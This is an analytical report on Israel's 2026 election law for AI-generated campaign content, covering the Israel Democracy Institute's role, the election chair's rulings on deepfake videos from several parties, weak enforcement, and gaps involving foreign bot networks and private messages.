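The Israel Democracy Institute's *Ensuring the Integrity of the 2026 Elections* (2026) says the Institute "secured" the labelling requirement in the proposed law, "based on IDI research". It also reports more than 60 meetings in the first half of the year.

The June opinion responds to a bill that already required labels, so it cannot be the source of that requirement. Earlier meetings may have prompted it, but others were pressing for the same thing. Ginzburg had asked Sohlberg for AI labels and a specialist adviser, according to Ynetnews' *AI disinformation and foreign meddling*. The Israel Internet Association also wrote to the election committee about deepfakes. In February, Sohlberg himself had invited the legislature to act.

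The labelling clauses in Ginzburg's bill and the Institute's opinion have almost the same wording, as do their explanations of what counts as an AI system. The Institute may have helped with Ginzburg's draft or borrowed from it, or both may have drawn on an earlier source. The Knesset enacted different wording.

The case that the Institute influenced the July rules is stronger. It had suggested that the chair issue guidelines, and its appendix recommended a notice throughout each video and separate marks for created and altered content, both of which Sohlberg adopted. Even these ideas may have come from elsewhere, since the Institute pointed him to a new European code of practice on labelling.

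The 2022 ban on anonymous election ads has a similar history. Lurie and Shwartz Altshuler had recommended transparency in campaign advertising in 2015 and 2020. The Knesset's law now requires ads in the 90 days before an election to name the person responsible for them. But a public committee under Dorit Beinisch, a former Supreme Court president, had made a similar proposal in 2017. In both cases the Institute made a real contribution by arguing early for something that became law, but the documents don't show that it secured either law.

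### The rules in the campaign

In late July Likud released an AI-generated video of Gadi Eisenkot, the former military chief who leads the Yashar party. It showed him turning away from a figure in an "Israeli unity" shirt and embracing Mansour Abbas, leader of the Arab party Ra'am. Critics thought the figure resembled Eisenkot's son Gal, who was killed in Gaza in 2023. The Jerusalem Post reported that Likud denied that the resemblance was intentional and replaced the figure with a woman.

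If viewers could take the embrace for real footage, the July rules would require a notice or symbol on screen throughout. If Likud displayed one, it would be presumed to have met the labelling duty, but it could still face a petition under Section 13 because the rules leave other legal duties in place. Likud might also argue that no label was necessary because the shirt made the scene an obvious allegory that nobody would mistake for a recording. A label would not have addressed the likeness to a dead soldier, which caused the most offence.

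On the day he issued the rules, Sohlberg ruled on a similar video from Bezalel Smotrich, the finance minister and leader of the Religious Zionism party. It showed Eisenkot shaking hands with Mahmoud Abbas, head of the Palestinian Authority, before Mansour Abbas joined them. Amir Ettinger of the news site ynet reported that Yashar and a voters' association had petitioned against it. A caption disclosed the use of AI, but Sohlberg found that Facebook users would not always notice it. He held that the video invented a political tie between Eisenkot and Mansour Abbas and ordered its removal under Section 13, according to Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026).

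Religious Zionism complied, then immediately reposted the video with an AI label, according to the news site Walla. This was a poor start for anyone who hoped labels would discourage such videos. But it is roughly what a transparency rule permits, and viewers of the second version had a better chance of knowing that the meeting never happened.

Eisenkot lost a case too. In *תב"כ 87/26* (election case 87/26), Sohlberg (2026) ordered him on 6 August to remove a video in which he walked past AI-generated soldiers, and to pay Likud 5,000 shekels. An AI label would not have changed the outcome, because the ruling rested on Section 2A, which bars campaigns from using public assets, including intangible ones such as army uniforms. Eisenkot argued that AI gave him no unfair advantage, because every candidate could use it. Sohlberg replied that generated soldiers were no different from actors in uniform.

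Sohlberg admitted that the case troubled him, because the army is central to Israeli politics and campaign law should not restrict the substance of debate. He thought Eisenkot had plenty of other ways to make his point. The concern about restricting debate applies more strongly to satire. The Jerusalem Post argued in its editorial that the law should cover deception but not caricature. Section 2A2 broadly does this because, unlike the ban the Institute proposed in January, it covers only content that people could mistake for authentic.

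Sohlberg also allowed offensive fantasy. On 1 October he rejected two petitions against another Religious Zionism video, which showed police dragging the Supreme Court's president and the attorney general through burning streets. Ettinger (2026), in *סולברג על סרטון ה-AI שפרסם סמוטריץ'* ("Sohlberg on the AI video that Smotrich published"), reports that Sohlberg personally found the video hard to watch and in bad taste, but saw no legal ground to remove it and left the judgment to voters.

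The removal orders all relied on older provisions, and none of these rulings punished a party for a missing label. The campaign before the 27 October vote therefore offers little evidence of what happens when a party ignores the new labelling duty.

Enforcement was also slow and cheap for the offender. Eisenkot's video had been online for 27 days when Sohlberg ordered its removal, though Likud had waited 11 of those days to petition. Costs of 5,000 or 8,500 shekels are unlikely to deter parties. Ginzburg's bill would have let the chair order immediate removal and hear the other side within 24 hours. It would also have tripled the maximum fine and the maximum prison term, the latter from six months to eighteen, because Ginzburg believed that parties were already treating violations as a calculated risk.

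### Anonymous and foreign accounts

Labelling depends on publishers the state can identify and bring before the chair. The Institute's brochure describes two foreign operations, exposed in late 2025, that had no such publisher. One used fictitious Arab Israeli organisations and AI-generated content to attract tens of thousands of followers. The other reached thousands of conservative Jewish Israelis through fake religious and lifestyle communities. If parties obey a labelling duty and such networks ignore it, the networks' unlabelled fakes could look more authentic.

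The problem is likely to grow. A study by the Knesset's research centre, which ynet reported in July, found that an open language model is now enough to run thousands of fake accounts that argue in fluent Hebrew. Ginzburg's bill would have required election ads on social media to state the account's location and banned coordinated networks that hide who is behind them. Mickey Levy's bill targeted political actors who use bots. Both bills went further than labelling, but they too would have been hard to enforce against operators abroad.

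As a partial remedy, the Institute suggested in June that the law presume somebody had paid for plainly inauthentic activity, such as a burst of likes from foreign profiles. The labelling duty would then apply unless the publisher proved that nobody had paid. This could expose a party that hides behind supposedly independent supporters, but it would do little against a foreign government, which has no reason to answer a petition in Jerusalem.

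The researchers acknowledged that the bill left out biased chatbots, the deliberate poisoning of information systems and the use of sensitive personal data to target voters. The bill is also weak against private messages. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel's First Elections in the Age of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which voters receive WhatsApp voice notes on election day, apparently from someone they know, warning of violence at the polling stations. The polls would probably close before anyone could trace the sender and file a petition.
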